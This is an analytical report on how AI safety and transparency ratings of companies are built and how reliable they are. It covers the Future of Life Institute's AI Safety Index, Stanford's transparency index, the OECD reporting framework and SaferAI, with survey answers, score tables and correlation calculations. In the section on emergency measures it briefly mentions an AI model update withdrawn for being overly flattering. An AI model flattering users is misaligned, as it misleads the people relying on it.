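The institute has to take official reports on trust, so an expert reading a false system card is no better placed to grade it than someone using a checklist. The panel's skill helps it judge vague or evasive documents, but helps much less when a document is well written and deliberately false.

The Future of Life Institute also based its indicators on what companies disclose. For instance, it can't see what they spend to prevent theft of their models, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks those models pose. A company could do well at one and badly at the other. The institute worries that its focus on documented practices undervalues things like safety culture.

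Another problem with the Current Harms domain is that four of its nine indicators are benchmark results. One reviewer described the domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute accepts that benchmarks miss many real harms and recommends treating the results as a minimum.

One advantage of the benchmarks is that outsiders can run them without the company's help. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got their best grade, a C-, in this domain and an F for Risk Assessment, where the evidence comes largely from what companies publish. Their low grades elsewhere may therefore be partly due to publishing little, as well as to bad practice. Mistral got an F in both domains, and reviewers found its benchmark results poor.

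### Mistral's objection

Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a French AFP report, covers Mistral's complaint about the treatment of open models at more length. Mistral considers the framework suited to closed models, which only their developer controls. Business customers who download an open model decide how to adapt and deploy it, and can build the safeguards their situation requires. Mistral told Axios that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models, which anyone can examine, are the check on that power.

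Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that he had expected more of a European company, given Europe's work on AI regulation, and that Mistral had ignored many requests to fill in the survey. Mistral says it complies with the EU's AI law. Tegmark's complaint about Mistral's conduct is fair, but he didn't address whether the index is biased against open models.

Boursorama gives a better answer, noting that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish many open models. All three scored higher than Mistral. The comparison is imperfect, because the institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulations they work under, so they may have received credit for practices their government required.

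The objection can also explain only part of Mistral's low score. The indicator that most obviously disadvantages open models, on preventing users from removing safeguards, is in Current Harms. If reviewers had given Mistral the same C- there as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, its overall score would still have been below 0.67, which is an F. Openness is also no reason to skip testing before release. Such testing arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

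Mistral has a point about who is responsible for safeguards after release. The index has no indicator for how well a developer helps its customers build their own safeguards, and it would be reasonable to expect this help from a company with open models.

### Comparing the editions

The institute lists its first edition under November 2024, but United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* dates the release to 11 December. In that edition, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each, and xAI a D-. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. Too much else had changed to conclude from the higher grades that these companies had become safer.

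Over four editions, the Future of Life Institute's scorecard covered six, seven, eight and then nine companies, with panels of seven, six, eight and then seven reviewers. It used 34 indicators in summer 2025, 35 that winter and 37 in July 2026. For the winter edition, the institute dropped two one-off tests of models' safeguards because it couldn't repeat them on newer models. It added other benchmarks and three indicators for joining voluntary commitments, including the institute's own statement against building superintelligence. Companies' participation in the survey also grew over time, so later reviewers had more to read.

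The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because six of July's seven reviewers had also graded in December and the July edition kept all 35 of December's indicators.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
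| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |

The changes in the top companies' scores are too small to interpret. If three people grade a domain and one of them changes a C to a B, the company's overall score rises by almost 0.06. OpenAI's score fell by half that amount, which was enough to lower its letter grade. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much as OpenAI's, but its grade stayed at C.

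The institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, for serious incidents and military use, so a change in a company's grade there may reflect the new questions. Meta's grade in that domain fell from a D+ to a D-, and one reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. The drop doesn't show that Meta treated children worse in 2026 than in 2025, because the December edition had no indicator for such incidents.

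Meta's improvement is more believable, since it rose in four domains whose indicators hadn't changed. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework, which changes what the company promises, and with more internal and external testing, which is a change in practice if Meta's account is true. Meta also answered the survey after skipping the previous one, and the index counts answering as an indicator under Information Sharing. xAI stopped answering, and its Information Sharing grade fell from a C to a D.

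DeepSeek's drop is harder to explain. Its governance grade fell from a D to an F on the same four indicators, and some reviewers complained that they had little to evaluate. They may have become less patient with its lack of disclosure, perhaps because the new summaries of US state laws raised their expectations.

The largest fall among the leaders was in Risk Assessment, where Anthropic and OpenAI both went from a B to a C+. A B requires 3.0, and the top score in July was OpenAI's 2.54, so both companies lost at least 0.46. The six indicators were the same, but the companies had new flagship models with new system cards. The reviewers criticised the lack of independent audits and of trials measuring how much a model helps people to cause harm. The Future of Life Institute had already criticised Anthropic in December for leaving out such a trial, but still published a B. The fall could be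 due to weaker testing or stricter grading.

The evidence is a better guide than the grades to what a company changed. Between December and July, Anthropic published the whistleblowing policy it had promised to publish and withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Anyone can confirm both changes in the documents, but its overall score moved by one hundredth of a point.

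## Questionnaires and reports filled in by the companies

Some of the evidence behind those grades came from the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's April survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded, while xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. A Stanford project and one that the OECD runs for the G7 countries also get AI companies to report on themselves, but in quite different ways.

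### The AI Safety Index survey

Most of the institute's questions are multiple choice. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, such as who investigates a report and whether the policy protects former employees. Seven are about testing by outsiders before release, three about the use of new models inside the company, and nine about safety teams, frameworks and emergency plans.

The survey has 35 questions, which matches the institute's method section, but the survey's introduction gives the number as 34. The mismatch comes from the part on outside testing, which has seven questions although its heading lists six. The institute had reworked that part to ask about testers' financial ties, and probably forgot to change the count. The same part still lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the models to answer about, although OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5.

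The rules on skipping questions matter more than these slips, which do little harm. Companies could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient to answer. A blank may mean that the company has no such practice, that it doesn't want to describe it, or that nobody had time. A company could also skip the rest of the whistleblowing part by ticking that nothing had changed since last year. Google DeepMind and Z.ai appear to have done this, so 15 of the 35 questions were each answered by at most three companies.

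### Clear answers, evasions and blanks

The institute asked companies whether a written policy requires them to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds their own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they never release the model. OpenAI ticked "No policy", an unflattering but clear answer.

Google DeepMind ticked "Other" and quoted its safety framework, in which it "aims" to share relevant information with governments when appropriate and helpful to safety, subject to confidentiality and proprietary considerations. An aim with so many conditions is not an obligation, so "No policy" was probably the accurate answer too. A hurried reviewer might still give Google DeepMind more credit than OpenAI.

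Meta's answer on its whistleblowing policy was more evasive. Meta ticked the option saying that it has a policy but doesn't publish it, and the institute asked why. Meta replied that the policy is comprehensive, that all its staff can read it, and that its public code of conduct summarizes it. It gave no reason for keeping the full policy private.

The most revealing omissions concern safety frameworks. Anthropic and Meta both described theirs as "substantially implemented". Companies that chose this option were asked to name the missing parts and say when they would be ready, but both left that space empty. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the missing part is, for example, a reporting template or the protection of the model weights.

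Sometimes a company's explanation contradicts the box it ticked. When asked whether the model it released was the one it had tested, Google DeepMind ticked the option that it had changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in its documentation. It then explained that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro and had not mentioned them in that model's summary card. A reviewer who looked only at the ticked box would have wrongly concluded that the changes were documented.

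The institute also made mistakes in handling the answers. It seems to have repeated this answer in OpenAI's column. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it had fully implemented its framework, but the institute described the implementation as still in progress in its grading sheet. Reviewers received both documents, so the credit they gave may have depended on which one they read.

Another question listed five emergency measures, including being able to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours and having held a full live drill in the past year. Z.ai seems to have ticked all five without adding anything. OpenAI ticked "Other" and wrote several paragraphs. It mentioned one event that outsiders can confirm, its 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering, but didn't say whether it had held a drill. Anthropic referred reviewers to three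 sets of its own documents.

Z.ai's answer looks the best but comes with the least evidence. The institute credits the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", probably because of the five boxes it ticked. Z.ai may well have that infrastructure, but a company that had never held a drill could tick the same boxes.

Companies were less forthcoming about staff numbers. When the institute asked roughly how many technical staff work in their safety teams, only Z.ai gave a figure, which was more than ten. OpenAI named two leaders and eight teams or projects, while Anthropic and Meta named teams and provided links. A list of eight teams can sound impressive without showing whether they contain twenty people or four hundred.

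### A hundred questions about openness

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each covering a piece of information about a company's foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which other products are built. A company gets one point for each piece of information it has disclosed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its indicators into three groups. The first 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds. Each indicator comes with notes on what earns the point and an example of a good answer.

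For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for information that ten companies had already published. The average score was 37 and the best was 54. For the second, in 2024, they asked companies to write reports that addressed all 100 indicators. Fourteen did so, and the average rose to 58.

Much of the increase came from information the companies had not made public before, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company, such as the computing power used for training. These new disclosures accounted for about half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

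Some of the rest may already have been public, but the researchers didn't find it. In 2025, they ran an AI agent alongside their own search for six companies that hadn't written reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Not every find would have earned a point, but a zero on an indicator in the first edition didn't always mean that the company had disclosed nothing.

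This index rates companies on what they disclose, so a company can raise its transparency score by filling in the form. This isn't gaming as long as its answers are true. IBM, for example, disclosed the cost of building its Granite model by writing that it was about $10 million. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, Z.ai ticked a box to say it had held an emergency drill, which is only a claim that the drill took place.

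The scoring procedure has no step for checking whether a figure is correct. Two researchers independently decide whether each answer contains what the indicator requires. In 2025, they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the others by discussion.

The researchers then send each company its provisional score and let it respond. In 2025, companies corrected, clarified or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average, and AI21 Labs' score rose by 19. Many of these changes must have made the scores more accurate, but companies with staff to spare for the correspondence have an advantage.

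### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The researchers announced the result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). Stanford University (2025) cautioned that this was the first edition to change the indicators, but more of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored.

Nine companies appear in both editions:

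| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | -2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | -5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | -6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | -9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | -14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | -29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | -37 |

(The 2025 paper also gives Anthropic's score as 43 and Meta's as 28, but only the figures in this table fit the reported average.)

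The average score of these nine companies fell six points, from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged under 22, while the five companies that dropped out must have averaged about 63. So roughly eleven points of the seventeen-point fall in the overall average came from replacing open companies with secretive ones.

Even the remaining six points don't directly measure lost disclosure, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers made 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones. Some became harder to meet, such as the one that used to give a company a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation" and now requires it to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as the one that now asks companies to name only their five largest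 sources of data instead of all of them. Companies can also get some points by naming the supplier that has the information they lack.

The nine unchanged indicators provide the best evidence that companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained its 2024 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the units of text that models process), but it gave no such figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its provider of computing power, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta still disclosed the type of chips it used, but no longer the number.

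A company could lose points without becoming more secretive about the same product. Mistral lost the point for publishing its model's weights because the researchers scored a different model, which Mistral had kept closed. Wan and colleagues give examples but no total for the nine indicators, so readers can't calculate how much of the fall came from reduced disclosure. Some companies clearly disclosed less, but the drop from 58 to 41 greatly overstates the change at a typical company.

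Companies also became less willing to take part. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven wrote reports, half as many as the year before. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency didn't suit businesses that sell to other businesses, though the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

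Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the December 2025 edition as current. Wan and colleagues expect later scores to rise because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. If they do, the increase will show that companies are obeying the law rather than volunteering the information.

### Effort or openness

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points. The other six, whose reports the researchers compiled, averaged 25.

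One explanation is that a company that makes the effort to work through the list can add facts that outsiders could hardly find, such as how it organises its teams. For 59% of the indicators on what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. The other explanation is that companies that are already open are more willing to write a report.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something outsiders would find even without its report, such as model weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, while the others averaged 3.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the second explanation accounts for part of the gap.

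Something other than writing a report may account for most of the gap in scores between companies with their own reports and those without. Writing a report couldn't help a company's score on six of the indicators. All 13 companies got the points for two of these, a change log and terms of use, so those two can't distinguish between them. On the other four, companies with their own reports averaged 2.6 points and those without averaged 1.5, or 58% as many. On the index as a whole, companies without their own reports earned 46% as many points. The gap is therefore nearly as large where a report couldn't help, though four indicators and 13 companies allow only a rough estimate.

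The individual scores support this. Excluding IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the companies that wrote reports averaged 36.5. Anthropic scored 46 without writing one, though it discussed its score at length with the researchers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that sell to businesses have more reason to be open, because those customers take on some of a model's risks and want to know how the company built it.

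Effort still made a difference for some companies. Nearly all of IBM's answers copied the format of the researchers' examples, which showed what would earn a point. This served the index's purpose because readers learned more about IBM's model. But if a questionnaire about safety practices supplied example answers, companies could copy those too, and readers wouldn't know whether the companies followed the practices they described.

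### The G7's questionnaire

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They then asked the OECD for ways to monitor whether organisations apply it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). In response, the OECD piloted a questionnaire and launched it in February 2025.

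The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* asks companies about the eleven actions in the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which cover subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. According to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 19 companies' answers were online by April 2025. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed submissions from 20 organisations, but the OECD's website gives a total of 25 reports for the first round. Late submissions may explain the difference, although the website also describes the analysis as covering all 25.

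Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu, and some advisory, research and educational institutions. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not submitted reports when the Future of Life Institute checked for its July index. The institute counts both a submission and a reply to its own survey as Information Sharing indicators, so a company can improve its case for a higher grade in that category by filling in two questionnaires.

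In September 2025, the OECD (2025) announced that leading AI developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail.

The answers show only that companies *report* taking these steps. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had more evidence on three of the same companies and gave none of them higher than a C+ for Risk Assessment. A company asked to describe its own risk management will naturally describe what it does and leave out what it doesn't, so an analysis of such answers is likely to find progress.

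The OECD's descriptions of the framework mention no score and no check of the answers against other evidence. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the framework is meant to promote transparency and help organisations learn from one another. It can do both without grades, since the answers are public and a company can look up how a competitor organises its tests. Participants also told the OECD that filling in the report improved coordination inside their organisations, which seems plausible because whoever completes the form has to find out what other departments do. But these benefits fall well short of the monitoring the G7 originally asked for.

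The OECD revised the framework after its first year to include smaller firms and organisations that use AI systems without developing them. IT-Online reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the new version.

### Which questions are hard to answer well without substance

The Stanford results show that far fewer companies answer when a question requires more than a description. The researchers checked whether each company published a list of its model's capabilities, test results for them, and the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. They checked the same three things for the model's risks and safeguards. The table gives the number of companies, out of 13, that earned each point.

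| Published item | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A company can list the risks it has considered in little more than an afternoon. Publishing test results takes more, because the company has to run the tests and accept that readers may dislike the results. If it also publishes the code and prompts, outsiders can check whether the results hold up. Capability results are the exception, and nearly every company publishes them because they help sell the model.

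Questions about whistleblowing show the same differences. Asking a company whether it has a policy is almost worthless, because it can truthfully answer yes however bad the policy is. The Future of Life Institute asked for more detail, but its multiple-choice options run from weak to strong, so companies can see which one looks best. When asked whether the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval, all three companies that answered chose the strongest option. The institute also asked for deadlines in days, and the appendix shows an answer from only one company.

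A questionnaire is more useful when it asks companies to attach their policies, because readers can then compare the answers with the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both provided links, so anyone can check what they claimed. For Meta, reviewers had to rely on the company's description and a public summary. Even when a company attaches an excellent policy, it may not use it in practice.

A question about how many times a whistleblowing policy was used last year is much harder to answer well with empty words, because an employee must have raised a concern and somebody must have recorded it. The company could invent a number, but a former employee could expose the lie. Calling a policy "comprehensive" carries no such risk. The institute's 16 questions on whistleblowing don't cover how many reports a company received or what it did about them.

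The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own. Forty in a year could mean that a company has serious problems or that its staff trust the reporting system, and zero could mean that there are no problems or that staff are afraid to report them. A rater would also need to know how many reports led to an investigation, how long each investigation took and whether anything changed. Companies would have to use the same definition of a report, because otherwise a company could lower its total by calling some reports informal enquiries.

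Questions about a specific event share some advantages with questions about numbers. In its section on outside testing, the institute asks who tested a particular model, with what access and for how long. The answers include details that companies wouldn't volunteer to impress a reviewer. OpenAI disclosed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hadn't directly evaluated GPT-5.5 because it lacked the capacity, and that testers need approval to publish results of tests done before the release. Google DeepMind disclosed that it pays its testers, though not for particular conclusions, and that it has the final say over what its model cards report about their work.

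Raters also differ in how they treat unanswered questions. Stanford gives a company zero for any indicator on which it discloses nothing, so the company has a reason to answer, while the institute lets its reviewers decide what a blank means. An explicit refusal is at least clearer than a blank. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't disclose the information for 33 of Stanford's 100 indicators, and Google did so for 30, sometimes giving a specific reason, such as the risk of revealing trade secrets about its computing power.

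Harder questions may reduce participation. Stanford received half as many company-written reports in the year it raised its standards, although the companies' stated reasons don't establish that the higher standards were the cause. The OECD simplified its form and attracted more pledges. If raters who depend on voluntary answers make their questions much tougher, the companies with the most to hide may stop replying.

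## Whether the ratings are consistent and measure safety practice

A rating can be wrong even when every company answers honestly, because raters infer safety practice from indirect evidence. Social scientists have the same problem when they measure intelligence or social class, and have developed ways to check their measurements. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these checks to computer systems that score people, and the checks work just as well for scores given to companies.

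### What a valid score requires

The first requirement is reliability. If the same evidence gets very different scores from different raters, or from the same rater in different months, the scores can't be measuring much. Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish several kinds. Four of them matter most for scorecards:

- Content validity: the indicators cover the thing that the score claims to measure, and nothing else.
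- Convergent validity: the scores agree with other measures of the same thing that researchers have already tested.
- Discriminant validity: the scores don't secretly track something else, such as how much a company publishes.
- Predictive validity: the scores predict relevant facts that the raters didn't use to calculate them.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a rating can do well on one of these and badly on another.

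A score that combines many indicators also needs defensible weights. In their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe weights as value judgements and advise testing how much the ranking changes under other reasonable choices. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute describes such a test in its methods.

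### How often two raters agree

For the 2023 transparency index, two researchers independently decided whether each of ten companies satisfied each of 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM reports that they agreed on 85.2% of these 1,000 decisions. This figure overstates the consistency of the scoring, because most companies failed most indicators, and two people who mostly guessed "no" would also agree often.

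A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that chance alone would produce and calculates how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers agreed on about 85% of the decisions, and their kappa was 0.67. Together these figures imply that chance would have produced agreement on about 55%, so the researchers achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. By a common convention, this is "substantial" agreement.

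*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports almost the same agreement for the next edition, at 85.3% of 1,400 decisions. Agreement rose to 89.4% in 2025. Wan and colleagues give no kappa for that edition, but it can be estimated from the average score before companies replied, which was about 31 out of 100. If both raters awarded points at that rate, kappa was about 0.75. The same calculation gives only about 0.5 for the study of the White House commitments.

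Even in 2025, which had the best of these figures, the two raters disagreed on 138 decisions, or between ten and eleven per company. They settled these by discussion, but another pair might have settled some differently. DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta and Google's two-point lead over Amazon therefore mean very little.

Agreement rates also measure only how consistently raters judged the evidence they had, not whether they found the right evidence. The Stanford team's search missed material that its AI agent found, so searching may cause as much error as judging.

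Readers know least about the reliability of the ratings that depend most on judgement. SaferAI's reviewers checked existing scores instead of producing their own, so there is no agreement rate to calculate. Stelling and colleagues revised the scores until little disagreement was left, which makes them more consistent but hides how far apart the raters would have been. Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard of model updates also doesn't show how much independent raters would disagree. The Future of Life Institute could calculate an agreement rate, since several experts grade the same domain independently, but it publishes only their averages.

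### Comparing the rankings

If several ratings all measure safety practice, they should rank the companies in roughly the same order. Three of the ratings cover enough of the same companies for a rough test.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 35 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 31 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | 41 |
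| Amazon | 18% | – | 39 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 14 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.87 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | 18 |

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, take each company's place in one ranking, subtract its place in the other, square the difference, and add up the squares. With *n* companies and *d* as the difference for each:

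ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have five rated companies in common. Among these, both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. SaferAI puts Meta third and Google DeepMind fourth, while the index reverses them. The squared rank differences therefore add up to 2, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Scores on the AI Safety Index and the transparency index have a correlation of 0.79 across the eight companies that both cover. The correlation between SaferAI's ratings and the transparency index is only 0.54, across six companies.

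These samples are tiny. Two random orderings of five companies would agree at 0.90 or better one time in 24. Two random orderings of six would agree at 0.54 or better about one time in seven, so that result is weak evidence of any agreement. The 0.79 is the most convincing result, because two random orderings of eight companies would agree that closely less than one time in 40.

The ratings agree mostly on which companies rank highest or lowest. The AI Safety Index and the transparency index have the same top three companies, but the correlation among the other five is only 0.20, mainly because DeepSeek ranks first of those five on transparency and second to last on safety. SaferAI and the transparency index both rank Anthropic first and xAI last, but they put the four companies in between in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.60.

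The correlations also depend on which edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is used. With the December 2025 scores instead of July's, the correlation with SaferAI drops from 0.90 to 0.70, because xAI was then slightly ahead of Meta. The correlation with the transparency index drops to 0.71, across seven companies. It isn't obvious which edition is the fairer comparison. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework of May 2025, and the transparency index covers companies' flagship models as of the same month, whereas the July index uses evidence up to June 2026. Some of the differences between the rankings may be real changes at the companies.

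### Comparing a rating with its own past

Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose school system scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can't have changed that much, so the scoring was probably unreliable.

DeepSeek's scores in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index have been unstable. The company scored 0.37 (F) in July 2025, 1.02 (D) in December 2025 and 0.47 (F) in July 2026, while Anthropic's score stayed between 2.64 and 2.67. Jacobs and Wallach point out that an unstable score can reflect real change as well as unreliable measurement, and DeepSeek's grade for Information Sharing, which went from F to C- to D-, may partly reflect what it had published. But when a company publishes little, reviewers have little evidence to assess, so one new document or one stricter reviewer can change its score a lot.

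The rank correlation between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions is 0.79 for the eight companies in both. The July edition has the same correlation with the transparency index, which has different makers and a different purpose. Since the ratings change this much in seven months, 0.79 is about as high a correlation with another rating as anyone could expect.

The transparency index has changed far more. Stanford CRFM notes that, among the six companies it scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. The correlation between the 2023 and 2025 rankings is −0.66, so the order largely reversed. Part of the change reflects what companies disclosed, as Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4. But the researchers had also rewritten most of the indicators, and the total scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

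A company's overall score can also stay stable while its component scores change a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which contains scores on SaferAI's criteria, gives xAI 5% for identifying risks and Meta 33%. SaferAI's revised study gives them 22% and 23%. xAI had rewritten its framework in between, which probably explains its rise, while Meta's fall could be due to a new framework text or to stricter scoring. Yet SaferAI's overall scores for the two companies moved by only one or two points over roughly the same period.

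### Why agreement may mean less than it seems

Agreement between ratings is good evidence of their accuracy only if they could have disagreed. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. It counts arrests as though they were crimes. Other systems that use arrests would probably give similar scores, but this agreement would create false confidence because they would all miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people.

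AI safety ratings may use documents as a proxy for safety practice, as COMPAS uses arrests as a proxy for crime. All three ratings reward companies for what they publish. If a company ran its tests badly but described them very well, all three might well score it too high and still agree with one another.

The Future of Life Institute also took the structure and much of the evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading. The AI Safety Index and the transparency index cover many of the same subjects. Both give credit for publishing the hidden instructions a model receives, running reward programmes for people who find weaknesses, naming outside testers, marking AI-generated content, reporting incidents and disclosing a whistleblowing policy. The correlations of 0.90 and 0.79 are therefore partly due to the ratings using the same facts.

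The transparency index is open about measuring disclosure, so it is fair for it to reward disclosure, but disclosure can be far from good conduct. For example, one point is for disclosing "if/how" a company respects website owners' requests to opt out of having their data collected for training. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned this point by naming the program that collects its training data from the web and explaining how website owners can opt out. But the wording might also let a company earn the point by admitting that it ignores such requests.

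The Future of Life Institute concluded that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on gaps between what executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public and how the companies act commercially and respond to proposed laws. The same doubt applies to the institute's own grades where they depend on commitments.

### Why raters disagree

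Investors have faced conflicting ratings of corporate responsibility for much longer. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, typically correlate above 0.9.

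Berg and his co-authors sorted hundreds of the agencies' indicators into common categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in scope, where one agency rates a subject that another leaves out, explained 38% of it. Differences in measurement, where agencies rate the same subject with different indicators and reach different results, explained 56%. Differences in how much weight agencies give each subject explained the remaining 6%. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that viewed a company favorably overall tended to give it better marks on individual subjects too.

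All three causes are visible in the AI ratings, but there are too few companies to calculate what percentage of the disagreement each one explains. Scope probably explains much of the weak correlation between SaferAI's ratings and the transparency index, where 12 of the 100 points are for how companies acquire training data and only 10 are for risks and the safeguards built into a model. Counting only those 10 points raises the transparency index's correlation with SaferAI from 0.54 to 0.75 but lowers its correlation with the AI Safety Index from 0.79 to 0.68. Narrowing the scope to safety therefore doesn't reliably make the ratings agree, at least in samples this small.

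Measurement differences are clearest in the ratings of safety frameworks, because SaferAI and the institute's panel used the same four groups of criteria and overlapping evidence. They disagreed on whether Meta or Google DeepMind had the better framework, but they disagreed much more about how good the frameworks were. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, a clear fail in most schools, while the panel gave it a B-. Anthropic had replaced its framework between the two ratings, but the new version lacked the pause promise and is unlikely to have been this much better. A rank correlation can't detect this difference because it measures only whether the raters put companies in the same order, not how good they think each company is.

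The rater effect is harder to check. One SaferAI researcher did most of the initial scoring, and some of the institute's experts may have graded several domains. An expert who admires Anthropic's openness could easily grade its testing more generously. The institute could look for this in its experts' individual grades.

### What weights do

Whistleblowing shows how far weights can differ. The transparency index has one indicator on it, worth 1% of the total. The AI Safety Index has three, all in a domain with only four indicators. If reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of a company's grade.

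SaferAI sets explicit weights, down to individual criteria. In the version the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, covering the risks known from research made up 5% of the total, and having the right experts on the internal team that looks for unknown risks made up about 1%. One could easily argue for a different ratio, since there may be no safeguard against an unknown risk.

Some rankings depend on how the scores are weighted. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but Google DeepMind scores higher on safeguards, 27% to 20%. If SaferAI raised the weight of safeguards from 25% to 35% and reduced the other three groups equally, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, and the correlation with the July AI Safety Index would rise from 0.90 to 1.00.

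Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are even closer in the AI Safety Index, with scores of 0.88 and 0.87. Their published letter grades are the same in five domains, but in Governance and Accountability Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai has an F. Z.ai's lead must therefore come from decimals that the letters don't show. If the gap in governance is half a grade point, raising that domain's share of the total from 16.7% to a little over 18% would put Alibaba Cloud ahead. The two companies are ranked fifth and sixth but are effectively tied.

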